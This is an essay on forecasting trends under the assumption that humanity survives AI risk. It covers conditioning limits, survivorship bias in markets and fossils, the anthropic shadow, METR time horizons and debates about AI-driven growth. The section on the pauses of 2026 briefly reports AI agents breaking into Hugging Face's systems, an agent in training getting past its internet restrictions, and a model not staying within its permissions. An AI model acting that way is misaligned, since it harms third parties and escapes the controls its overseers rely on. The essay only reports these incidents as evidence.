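The economist from the earlier example thought a halt had a 4% chance, which rose to 80% when she assumed survival. Suppose a hundred trends all hold if development continues and all break if it halts. Assuming survival then lowers each trend's chance of holding from 96% to 20%. This 76-point drop is about five times the limit for independent trends.

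The total is still 6.6 bits. The change in her view of a halt uses 3 of them, counted only once because the trends all follow from the halt. If the hundred trends were independent, changes of this size would need about 300 bits, which corresponds to a chance of survival below one in 10^90. A common cause can therefore produce a wide departure that would be far less probable if it required separate causes.

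So the reply may well be right about wide departures from the expected world, but the low chance of survival isn't enough to establish it. Survival would also have to come mainly through causes that affect many things at once, such as a war or a collapse. The lucky initialisation is not such a cause, and a mistaken argument for doom might not be one either, since the forecaster may have been right about everything except the danger.

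When trends share a cause, such as a halt in development, the forecaster can apply the limit separately to worlds with and without a halt. Holenstein extends his result to quantities that are independent once the value of some further variable is fixed, and the halt can serve as that variable. In the economist's example, people survive in 8 of the 40 worlds with a halt, or 20%. If her hundred trends are otherwise independent, assuming survival moves them by at most 9 points on average from what she would expect given a halt alone. Where development continues, people survive in only 2 of 960 worlds, and the limit is 18 points.

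She should therefore spend most of her effort on the few large causes and how each affects the trends. Data from years without a halt may be of little help in forecasting wages after one, and the limit doesn't make up for that. It only means that once she has a good forecast for a world with a halt, also assuming that people survived usually changes that forecast less.

### Many small changes or one large one

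Survival might also depend on the combined effect of many factors. Suppose there are ten independent ones, such as the pace of AI research, the caution of companies and the competence of governments. The forecaster scores each by how far it departs from what she expects, with positive scores for safer outcomes. Each score follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People survive if the scores add up to more than 10, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,300.

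Given survival, each score averages about 1.1. The largest of the ten averages about 2.6, compared with 1.5 when survival isn't assumed. Survival usually comes from ten modest improvements because extreme scores are so rare in a normal distribution, whose density falls exponentially with the square of the score. The squares of ten scores of 1 add up to 10, compared with 100 for one score of 10 and nine of 0, so the even split is about e^45 times as likely.

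This is an instance of the Gibbs conditioning principle. If we assume that the average of many independent quantities was unusual, and their extreme values are rare enough, each quantity behaves almost as if it came from a slightly altered distribution in which that average is typical. *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (Armendáriz and Loulakis, 2009) contrasts this with the behavior of quantities with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Insurance claims are a common example.

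Suppose an insurer has two independent policies, and the chance that its loss on each exceeds x million is 1/x², for any x above 1. The chance that it loses more than 100 million on at least one policy is about one in 5,000. The chance that it loses more than 50 million on both is one in 6.25 million. If the insurer has lost over 100 million in total, the cause is far more likely to be one huge claim than two large ones.

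Probabilists call this the principle of a single big jump. Armendáriz and Loulakis prove that when tails are heavy, one quantity accounts for nearly all of a very large total, while the others keep their original distribution and remain nearly independent. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes a 2013 example by Foss and colleagues with two quantities from one family of distributions. As the total grows, the two contribute equal shares if the tails are light, but one contributes almost everything if they are heavy.

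A forecaster has to respond differently to the two patterns. If many small changes saved people, no single trend would look strange, and each old trend line would still be a fair first guess. But the errors would all be in the same direction. A forecast that combined ten factors would miss by more than three standard deviations even though each factor was only about one standard deviation off, so the forecaster should adjust all ten a little.

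If one big jump saved people, she should keep nine of the ten forecasts as they are and discard the tenth. She may not know which one to discard. If the ten factors are equally likely to have jumped, each forecast has a 90% chance of being sound, and spreading the jump across all ten would spoil nine good forecasts. She would do better to write ten scenarios, each with a different factor far from its trend.

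Both patterns appear in the survival stories from the previous section. Karnofsky described several ordinary precautions that each help, which resembles many small changes. In most of the pessimist's survival worlds, only one of the four layers of protection works, which is closer to a single jump.

The heavy-tailed result also becomes accurate only as the total becomes extreme, and a 1% outcome may not be extreme enough. It can fail when quantities share a cause. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines heavy-tailed quantities that depend on a common factor, and in some of its examples a large total need not come from one quantity alone. A jump in one factor can also affect the other nine, which will not stay on trend if the jump is a world war.

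### Are survival worlds more diverse?

The reply to MacAskill uses a simple model to support its claim that survival worlds are more diverse when survival is unlikely. Possible worlds are points on a plane, and their probabilities follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on the expected world. Other points, which the reply calls attractors, are scattered over the plane. Each attractor stands for either extinction or survival, and every world has the same outcome as its nearest attractor.

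If attractors for extinction surround the centre of the hill, people survive only in islands around the scattered survival points, and these islands may lie far apart. The reply concludes that the variance of survival worlds tends to be high when survival is unlikely.

For a counterexample, suppose a world is described by a single number drawn from the standard normal distribution, and people survive only if that number exceeds 3. Survival then has a chance of 0.13%, far below the economist's 1%. Yet nearly all the survival worlds are unusual in the same way. Their standard deviation is about 0.27, compared with 1 among all worlds, because values above 3 become rare so quickly that 98% of the survival worlds lie between 3 and 4.

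If people also survive below −3, the chance of survival doubles to 0.27%, and the standard deviation rises to 3.3, about twelve times what it was. Survival is now more likely and survival worlds are more diverse, the opposite of what the reply's claim would suggest. The diversity increased because the second survival region is on the far side of the centre.

The same thing happens in the reply's own model. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data*, use the general rule that restricting a standard normal distribution to a convex region never increases its variance in any direction. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The worlds nearest to a given attractor form a convex region, because the points closer to that attractor than to another lie on one side of a straight line, and the region consists of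 the points on that attractor's side of every such line.

Each attractor's island is therefore no more varied than the original hill, so any extra variance must come from the distance between islands. If there is only one survival attractor, the assumption of survival can't increase the variance. Removing survival attractors makes survival less likely, but it may also leave only one island that matters.

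Even when there are several islands of survival, one may be more probable than all the others combined. If people survive above 3 or below −4, about 98% of survival worlds are above 3. The standard deviation across survival worlds is 1.15, only a little more than across all worlds.

The mathematics of rare events gives a reason to expect this kind of concentration. Under Sanov's theorem, set out in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (2025), the chance of an unusual mix of results in n independent trials shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the relative entropy between the unusual mix and the expected one, measured with natural logarithms. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, 65 heads are about a thirteenth as likely as 60. In 1,000 tosses, 650 heads are roughly a hundred billion times less likely than 600. So someone who knows only that at least 600 of the 1,000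 tosses came up heads can be confident that the number was not much higher.

Climate scientists have found something similar in extreme weather. *Applications of large deviation theory in geophysical fluid dynamics and climate science* (2021) describes a rare event as happening in "the least unlikely of all the unlikely ways". *Fingerprinting Heatwaves and Cold Spells and Assessing Their Response to Climate Change* (2020) compares the Russian heatwave of 2010 with simulated summers from a climate model, selected for extreme heat in the same place. The patterns of temperature and pressure looked much alike, so the real heatwave was extraordinary for a summer but typical of extreme heatwaves in that region.

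Heatwaves are more varied across the whole northern hemisphere. *The Typicality of Regimes Associated with Northern Hemisphere Heatwaves* (2024) sorts the large-scale weather patterns behind them into several classes, and events within a class tend to resemble each other. A forecaster who knew only that there had been a heatwave somewhere would have to consider all the classes, but she could say much more about it if she also knew its class.

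Survival may be more like the hemisphere than like one place in Russia. Outcomes concentrate on a single pattern only if one route is much more likely than the others, and the formal versions of the Gibbs principle include a similar condition. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states the principle for a convex set of permitted outcomes, in which a single distribution lies closest to the original. A set with two equally close regions on opposite sides would not meet this condition. There are also few routes to survival, and their probabilities are rough judgements, so the most likely route doesn't stand out from the next as clearly as it would with a thousand coin tosses.

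The route table in the previous section provides a good argument for the reply's view. In that table, assuming survival nearly removed the one course of events that had seemed likely and left three others to share most of the probability. Those three were already possible. Conditioning only removes worlds, but it can remove the one large group of similar worlds that had made the rest safe to ignore. In such a case, the worlds that remain are more varied than the original set, because the most likely course was both uniform and deadly and no single alternative replaced it.

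How diverse the survival worlds are also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The route table lists a stall in AI progress and an enforced halt separately, and together they make up 56% of the survival worlds. Someone planning a pension might treat them as one, since in both cases people grow old in an economy where AI has not become much more powerful. A lawyer drafting rules for AI developers would have to distinguish them, because only an enforced halt requires a government able to police those developers.

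## What trends look like in records that only survivors leave

Nobody can collect data from the survival worlds of 2060, but economists have prices from stock markets that lasted through wars and revolutions, and biologists have fossils from groups that escaped extinction for hundreds of millions of years. Researchers in both fields have studied how survivors' records differ from those of all the markets or groups that started out. A simple gambling game explains much of what they found.

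### A gambler who never goes broke

A gambler bets one coin at a time on fair tosses and must stop if she runs out. Her fortune is a symmetric random walk, which moves from k coins to k + 1 or k − 1 with equal probability. In *One-dimensional random interlacements*, Camargo and Popov (2016) work out how such a walk behaves if it never reaches zero.

In a fair game, a gambler with k coins has a k/N chance of reaching some larger fortune N before she goes broke. Winning the next toss would raise that chance to (k + 1)/N. Among gamblers who do reach N, the share who win the next toss is therefore

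1/2 × ((k + 1)/N) / (k/N) = (k + 1)/(2k).

These odds don't depend on N, so in the limit they also describe gamblers who never go broke. With one coin left, such a gambler wins the next toss 100% of the time, because a loss would have ended her game. With two coins she wins 75% of the time, with ten 55%, and with a hundred 50.5%, even though every toss is fair. The closer she is to ruin, the more the assumption of survival distorts her record.

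Someone who saw only these gamblers would see their fortunes rise quickly at first and then more slowly. Starting from one coin, they have about 8 on average after 25 tosses and 16 after 100. Their fortunes would also look unusually safe. One of them with 100 coins has only a 10% chance of ever falling to 10, while an ordinary gambler who kept playing would be certain to fall that far.

The general method is called Doob's transform. It multiplies the ordinary chance of each step by the prospects of survival after that step, then divides by the prospects before it. This makes steps towards safety more likely and steps towards danger less likely. *Fluctuations of Discrete-Time Random Walks* (2026) includes a proof that links the transform to finite records. As the required survival time grows, the early steps of walks that last that long come to follow the transformed odds.

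The distortion fades with distance from ruin only because the game is fair. *Harmonic functions and stationary distributions for asymptotically homogeneous transition kernels on Z⁺* (2013) applies Doob's transform to walks that drift downward. Suppose the gambler wins only 40% of tosses. Among the few gamblers who reach a great fortune before going broke, the win rate is 76% when they hold two coins and about 60% when they hold a hundred. Among those who last a very long time, whether or not they get rich, the win rate at a hundred coins is 50.5%, still well above 40%. Someone who thinks humanity is drifting towards disaster should therefore expect survival to distort trends even in worlds some distance from the danger.

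### Stock markets that stayed open

Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, point out that studies of investment returns usually take for granted that the securities survived long enough to enter the data. They find that among these survivors, riskier securities seem to have paid more, even if investors were never rewarded for taking the risk.

The gambling game shows how this can happen. Suppose two share prices both stand ten units above the level at which their markets would close for good. Each price is equally likely to rise or fall at every step, but the first moves by one unit and the second by five, so the second could reach closure in two steps. Among markets that never close, the first price rises on its next step 55% of the time and gains 0.1 units on average, while the second rises 75% of the time and gains 2.5.

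Brown and colleagues apply their result to the equity premium puzzle, the finding that American shares have outperformed safe assets by more than standard economic theory can explain. Some of that premium might exist only because the American market survived.

*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) compares share price indexes for 39 countries, going back to the 1920s. From 1921 to 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, the American rate multiplies an investment by about 23 and the median rate by less than 2. These figures leave out dividends, and the median is sensitive to the data and methods used. *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the paper, gives 4.73% for the United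 States and 1.5% for the median.

Survival alone can't explain a gap this large. If a market had an even chance of lasting the century, assuming that it lasted can at most double the probability of any particular return. The choice of country probably matters more, because one of the 39 markets had to rank first and economists then studied that one most closely. The United States may also have had better institutions or safer borders, and a ranking of countries can't separate such advantages from luck.

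For someone saving for retirement, the chance of a bad outcome matters as much as the average. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2022), in *Stocks for the long run*, used returns from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019 to simulate many possible thirty-year investments. They estimate that a diversified investor has a 12% chance of losing money after inflation. Their broad sample reduces survivorship bias, but much uncertainty remains because the period contains only five complete, separate thirty-year stretches and one world war can ruin investors in many countries at once.

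Even broad samples can leave out failures. According to CFA Institute's *What Price Risk*, critics faulted a well-known international data set for excluding markets that collapsed, such as Russia's, or faded, such as Austria's after the war. The researchers later added more markets.

The pattern in survivors' records also depends on how the others failed. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues stress this in their work on mutual funds, where a fund may close after one bad period or only after poor results over several. Suppose every fund closes after two bad years in a row. Then each surviving fund had a good year after every earlier bad one, and an investor might conclude that funds tend to recover from losses. Similarly, the historical record shows humanity recovering from every past plague and war, perhaps partly because a disaster without a recovery could have left nobody to write about it.

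### Groups of species that lasted

Many groups of animals seem to have produced new species quickly at first and then more slowly. Biologists have looked for causes in climate, empty habitats and how animals develop. Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, show that looking only at groups that survived can produce the same pattern, even if the underlying rates never changed. They build on work by Nee and colleagues and call the effect the "push of the past".

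In their model, each species splits in two at a constant rate λ and dies out at a constant rate μ. A group that starts from a single species is as vulnerable as the gambler with one coin. Let s be the chance that one species still has living descendants at the end of the period. If it splits at once, the chance that at least one of the two resulting species has living descendants is 1 − (1 − s)², or s(2 − s), which is 2 − s times the chance without the split. Among groups that survive, early splits are therefore 2 − s times as frequent as usual, or almost twice as frequent when survival is unlikely. The first species also can't have died out before it split. The group therefore grows at a rate of about 2λ at first, while the long-run rate is only λ − μ.

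Budd and Mann consider a group that began 500 million years ago and has 10,000 species today. They assume that each species has a 50% extinction rate per million years, which implies a splitting rate of about 51%. Only 2.1% of groups with these rates would last that long. The surviving groups initially grow at about a hundred times the long-run rate of roughly 1% per million years. Steady growth at the long-run rate would have produced only about 210 species.

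A higher extinction rate makes the early burst larger, because a group in greater danger needs more luck to survive. A biologist who picks an unusually large group to study adds a further distortion, since early luck is the easiest way for a group to become large. An economist who studies the most successful stock market has the same problem.

The model shows that survival could be enough to explain the bursts, but real groups may also have had other advantages. Budd and Mann's best comparison is with placental mammals. Rates estimated by other researchers imply that growth fell from 1.4 to 0.1 per million years over 5 to 10 million years, which closely matches their reconstruction of how fast the animals' bodies changed. The evidence from trilobites is less clear. *Reassessing a cryptic history of early trilobite evolution* notes that estimated rates of change stayed fairly even through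 the Cambrian period, so any early burst must have ended quickly.

Immune cells allow a more direct test because they evolve within weeks. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* examines B cells, which mutate and compete to bind to a foreign substance. In family trees reconstructed from the surviving cells, binding strength rose quickly at first, then more slowly. The researchers fitted a model to the cell population, used it to predict binding strength among the survivors' ancestors alone, and found a similar pattern.

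The survivors in all these models were lucky, but survivors may also have been sturdier from the start. Older groups of marine animals are more likely than young ones to survive an extinction event, and biologists have proposed ways a group might toughen with age. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, fit the fossil record with a model in which no group changes. The fragile groups die out first, so the old ones that remain are mostly robust. In that case, long survival is evidence of future safety, unlike the survival of a gambler who was only lucky.

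### Disasters that nobody could have recorded

Researchers disagree about whether our own survival is evidence of safety. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people underestimate dangers that would have wiped them out. In their example, a volcanic catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in a certain period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of a thousand such planets, 500 would have no catastrophe, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. A catastrophe would then appear in the past of 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, although the true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive a catastrophe, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common catastrophes were.

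The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past disasters that nobody could be around to discover. Ćirković and colleagues think it affects estimates for asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, because those estimates rely heavily on traces found on Earth. Other evidence can avoid this problem. For example, astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes without relying on craters. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts that the shadow exists and estimates that in most plausible cases it reduces the expected time Earth will stay habitable by a factor of ten to a hundred.

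In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas denies that the anthropic shadow biases estimates the way survivorship does. According to a summary quoted in Rose's forum discussion of the paper, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare, and this cancels the effect of the missing records.

Trammell, a participant in that discussion, supposes that the risk of a supervolcano killing everyone is either 1/2 or 1/10 each year, and that both seem equally likely at first. People then survive the first year, which had a 50% chance of happening under the high risk and a 90% chance under the low one. The probability of the high risk therefore falls from 50% to 5/14, or about 36%. The calculation would be the same if the question were how often it rains and the first day had been dry. A real shadow would require the probability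 to fall by less than this, or not at all.

A formula from the 2010 paper supports the critics. Let α be the chance of a disaster on each of N occasions, and β the chance that a disaster is lethal. The probability that exactly k disasters happen and people survive them all is

(number of ways to choose k of the N occasions) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k.

The lethality β appears only in the last factor, which does not depend on α. So if a forecaster's initial beliefs about α and β are independent, she should draw the same conclusion from the record about how often disasters happen, whether they are deadly or harmless.

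The example of the thousand planets doesn't contradict this, because it concerns a different question. The 9% would mislead someone who pooled the records of only the inhabited planets, like an economist who studies only markets that stayed open. A person who did this would find survivors to study at any rate of disaster, so she can't infer the rate from their survival. Nobody picked Earth from a list of survivors, so its survival can count as evidence about the rate.

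A defender could reply that people can only ever find themselves on a planet that survived. Trammell says this produces a shadow only if one first fixes a date and then considers only the worlds where someone is alive on that date, without treating the dangerous worlds as less likely because they had less chance of lasting that long. He and another participant, Finnveden, agree that such a rule would work but can't find anyone who has argued for it. Finnveden also considers a more common rule, which has people reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. With two planets, it puts the probability of the high risk at 38.5% instead of about 36%, a small difference. On this evidence, the critics have the better argument. Ćirković and colleagues are still right that the absence of a disaster from the record doesn't make its probability zero, but the same is true of any event,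 including those that don't threaten survival.

### Trends in humanity's own past

Survival has probably done little to distort the economic data of the last hundred years. Suppose nuclear weapons left humanity only a 90% chance of surviving the twentieth century. A growth rate that had a 20% chance beforehand would have at most a 22% chance given survival. A forecaster should worry more about which countries her data come from.

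Her larger problem is that survival may select outcomes much more strongly in the future she wants to forecast than it did in the past, as it does for the economist with the 1% estimate. Suppose the gambler has held about a hundred coins for years and has won half her tosses. The casino then raises the stake from one coin to fifty. She is now two losses from ruin, and if we assume she never goes broke, her chance of winning the next toss is 75%. She couldn't have inferred that figure from her record, because she compiled it when the stakes were low.

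Records from survivors of comparable dangers would be a better guide, and their bias is useful for this purpose. Budd and Mann consider a group of animals reduced to a single species by a mass extinction 250 million years ago. At its ordinary growth rate, the group would have an average of about three species today, counting all the cases in which it dies out. With their rates, it has only about a 1% chance of surviving, but if it does, they expect about 240 species. A biologist should correct for survivorship when estimating how such groups usually fare, but use the 240 when estimating what the group would look like if it survived.

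## Sorting trends into those to keep and those to drop

A forecaster who has listed the ways people might survive still has to decide which of today's trends to carry into each kind of survival world. She can take them one at a time. She names what drives the trend, asks whether the route to survival changes that driver, and then gives the trend one of four marks:

- Kept: the driver works as before, so the old line is still the best forecast.
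- Bent: the driver still works but with more or less force, so the trend keeps its direction and changes its pace.
- Broken: something else now determines the outcome, so the old line is no guide.
- Reversed: the trend changes direction.

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making an AI model, could receive any of these marks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If better chips let a dollar buy 30% more calculation each year, and companies spend 3.5 times as much on their largest training run as they did the year before, training compute grows by a factor of 1.3 × 3.5, or about 4.6, a year.

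If both drivers continue, the trend is kept. If investors freeze the budgets, compute still grows by 30% a year, so the trend is bent. If a government caps the size of training runs, the cap determines the figure and the trend is broken. If a war destroys the chip factories and the old chips wear out, the trend is reversed. A forecaster could not have worked out the 30% from the total of 4.6 alone.

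### The Lucas critique

Expectations are among the drivers that forecasters most easily miss. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in economic data reflects how people behaved under the policies of the time. When policy changes, people change their behaviour, and the pattern may disappear.

Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. For years people expect 2%, and actual inflation varies around that figure. An economist finds from the records that unemployment is 4.5% in years when inflation is 3%. She concludes that inflation of 6% would bring unemployment down to 3%, and the government tries it. This works until workers and firms come to expect 6% and set wages accordingly. Unemployment then returns to 5%, and inflation is still 6%. Her data were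 accurate, but the pattern held only while people expected 2% inflation, and the policy she recommended changed what they expected.

A ban on large training runs would be a change of policy too, and its effects would depend on how long people expected it to last. If companies expected it to last six months, they would probably keep building data centres to be ready when it ended, but if they expected forty years, they would cancel their orders, perhaps before the ban took effect.

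Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Population forecasts have a similar basis, because everyone who will be over 34 in 2060 has already been born. But powerful AI would change the available technology, so his remedy helps least in the worlds where such AI exists.

### Five trends and four routes

The table below applies the procedure to training compute and four other trends, over roughly the first ten years after each route begins. These are the starting points:

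- AI task length, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has recently doubled about every four months.
- Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). Their use had been growing by about 12% a year, and the agency projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030.
- Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century.
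- The world's population is a little over 8 billion and grows by less than 1% a year. The United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

"Stall" and "collapse" mean what they did in earlier sections. The enforced halt is a government ban on larger training runs. Successful control means very powerful AI systems exist and do what people want, including cases where they turned out to be safer than the forecaster feared.

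| Trend | Stall | Enforced halt | Successful control | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Bent: larger runs no longer pay, but chips still improve | Broken: the legal limit sets the size | Bent: AI labour speeds up chip-making, while power supply may slow it | Reversed: chips wear out and nobody can replace them |
| AI task length | Broken: the improvements behind it have ended | Bent: developers can still improve the software around existing models | Broken: AI systems outgrow tasks that people can be timed on | Reversed: few computers still run |
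| Data-centre electricity | Bent: training stops growing, but use of existing AI spreads | Bent: the same, if the ban allows use | Bent: AI workers need power, so demand rises faster | Reversed: electricity grids fail |
| Output per person | Kept: ordinary invention continues | Bent: controls on chips also hamper other industries | Broken: the supply of human workers may no longer limit output | Reversed: trade and factories stop |
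| Population | Kept: births and deaths hardly change | Kept: the same | Bent: better medicine lowers death rates | Reversed: hunger and disease raise them |

These marks are judgements, and a more detailed story could change many of them. A halt that followed a nuclear war would look more like the last column than the second. A stall that bankrupted the AI companies might cause a recession before output per person returned to its old path. A ban that lasted only two years would leave most of the economic trends where they were.

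The table can still help people plan. Someone saving for a pension can use ordinary population forecasts, and nearly ordinary growth forecasts, in the first two columns. Her growth assumptions matter most under successful control, where economists disagree about what would happen. An electricity company has a harder problem, because it would have to change its demand forecast on all four routes.

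### What the AI figures measure

The nonprofit METR tests AI systems on tasks that skilled people have also done. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system is expected to complete with 50% probability. The tasks come mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can work unsupervised for two hours, or that it can do any two-hour job.

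The growth of these horizons has already surprised people who extrapolated it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast for the end of 2026. The best system at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. The forecaster raised the extrapolated estimate slightly, to 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the five-hour system, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours.

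METR's tasks then became too easy. In January 2026, METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. Since May, METR has warned on its page that values above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on new tests in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems did worse where a task needed judgment. When METR asked the systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful.

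The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

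Estimates from real work inside AI companies are far lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply tasks 33 and 41 times as long. If performance on real tasks improved as fast as on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of only about 20 months. Naam argues that it has improved more slowly, so the gap is widening.

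The two measures probably have different causes. Companies can train AI systems by trial and reward on tasks that a computer can check, which is much harder when success is vague or takes months to appear. A forecaster predicting AI's effect on wages should therefore be careful about using the benchmark trend, even in worlds where they keep it.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into a single scale. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites Epoch's estimate that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so at 14 points a year the horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

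### Is AI now a driver of AI progress?

Anthropic's capability trend seems to have steepened. METR studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI assistance.

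METR was very unsure of these numbers. It thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, that the index might overstate progress because it favours tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

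Whether to keep or drop the acceleration depends partly on what drives it. If money drives it, a collapse in investment would end the acceleration, but if AI labour does, progress might continue through an investment slump for as long as researchers kept their existing AI systems. A ban on large training runs that left those systems in use might also slow progress less than intended.

### The pauses of 2026

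AI companies interrupted some of their work in 2026, which gives a small test of these ideas. In July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

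On 20 September an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, and set no end date (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The model's successor was on sale by late November (Zvi, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*), so customers waited a month or two longer for a new model.

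The published figures show no slowdown. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October, up from 23% in March. The median researcher's daily use of agents, measured at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October. The clearest change was in safety work, where staff time grew by 77% between January and September. OpenAI says the growth sped up after the July incident. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but three of its unreleased models still finished training between July and October.

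A slowdown would have been hard to see anyway. At 14 points a year, two weeks without progress would leave Epoch's index only about half a point lower than it would otherwise have been, and a comparison between March and October could not reveal a dip in August. Rival companies also kept working. More importantly, the pauses were voluntary and everyone could expect them to end, so investors had little reason to cancel data centres or chip orders. By Lucas's reasoning, the response to a short pause is weak evidence about how companies would respond to a ban they expected to last for decades.

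### The dispute over economic growth

Output per person under successful control is the most disputed entry in the table. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask whether AI that could replace human workers in most jobs would make the world economy grow roughly 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. They find this plausible but warn against high confidence.

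Their main argument is that AI workers can multiply much faster than people can. Suppose an AI worker produces enough in a year to pay for another one, and its owners reinvest 30% of what it produces. The AI workforce and its output then grow by 30% a year. If a larger workforce also makes more discoveries, growth speeds up. For example, if each doubling of the workforce raises output per worker by 10%, growth rises from 30% to 33% a year after the first doubling, which takes less than three years.

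GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, extends this loop to a whole economy. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI take over a growing share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Both works assume that workers, machines and research will combine to produce output as they have in the past. GATE also relies on the relationship between computing power and what AI can do. Neither assumes that the workforce will keep growing slowly, as it has in every modern economy.

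In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explain why growth might stay modest. If every product needs many different tasks, the tasks that machines can't do well come to limit total output. In one standard version of the argument, where tasks are poor substitutes for one another, making a share s of the economy's tasks free multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). Software is 2% of the economy, so making it free would raise output by only about 2%. Making half of all tasks free would double output, 90% would multiply it by 10, and 99% by 100.

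Automating half of all tasks over twenty years would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. Automating 90% would add about 12 points, and 99% about 26. So even someone who accepts the bottlenecks could expect close to explosive growth if AI took over nearly all tasks within two decades. Much of the disagreement is about how long the last tenth of tasks will take to automate.

This argument keeps the observation that past automation didn't speed up growth for long. Machines took over most farm work, and farming became a small part of the economy while growth continued at about 2% a year. AI research also shows signs of bottlenecks. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

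Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their forecast on the speed at which people have adopted new technology in the past. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from the slow changes organisations make to use them. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades too.

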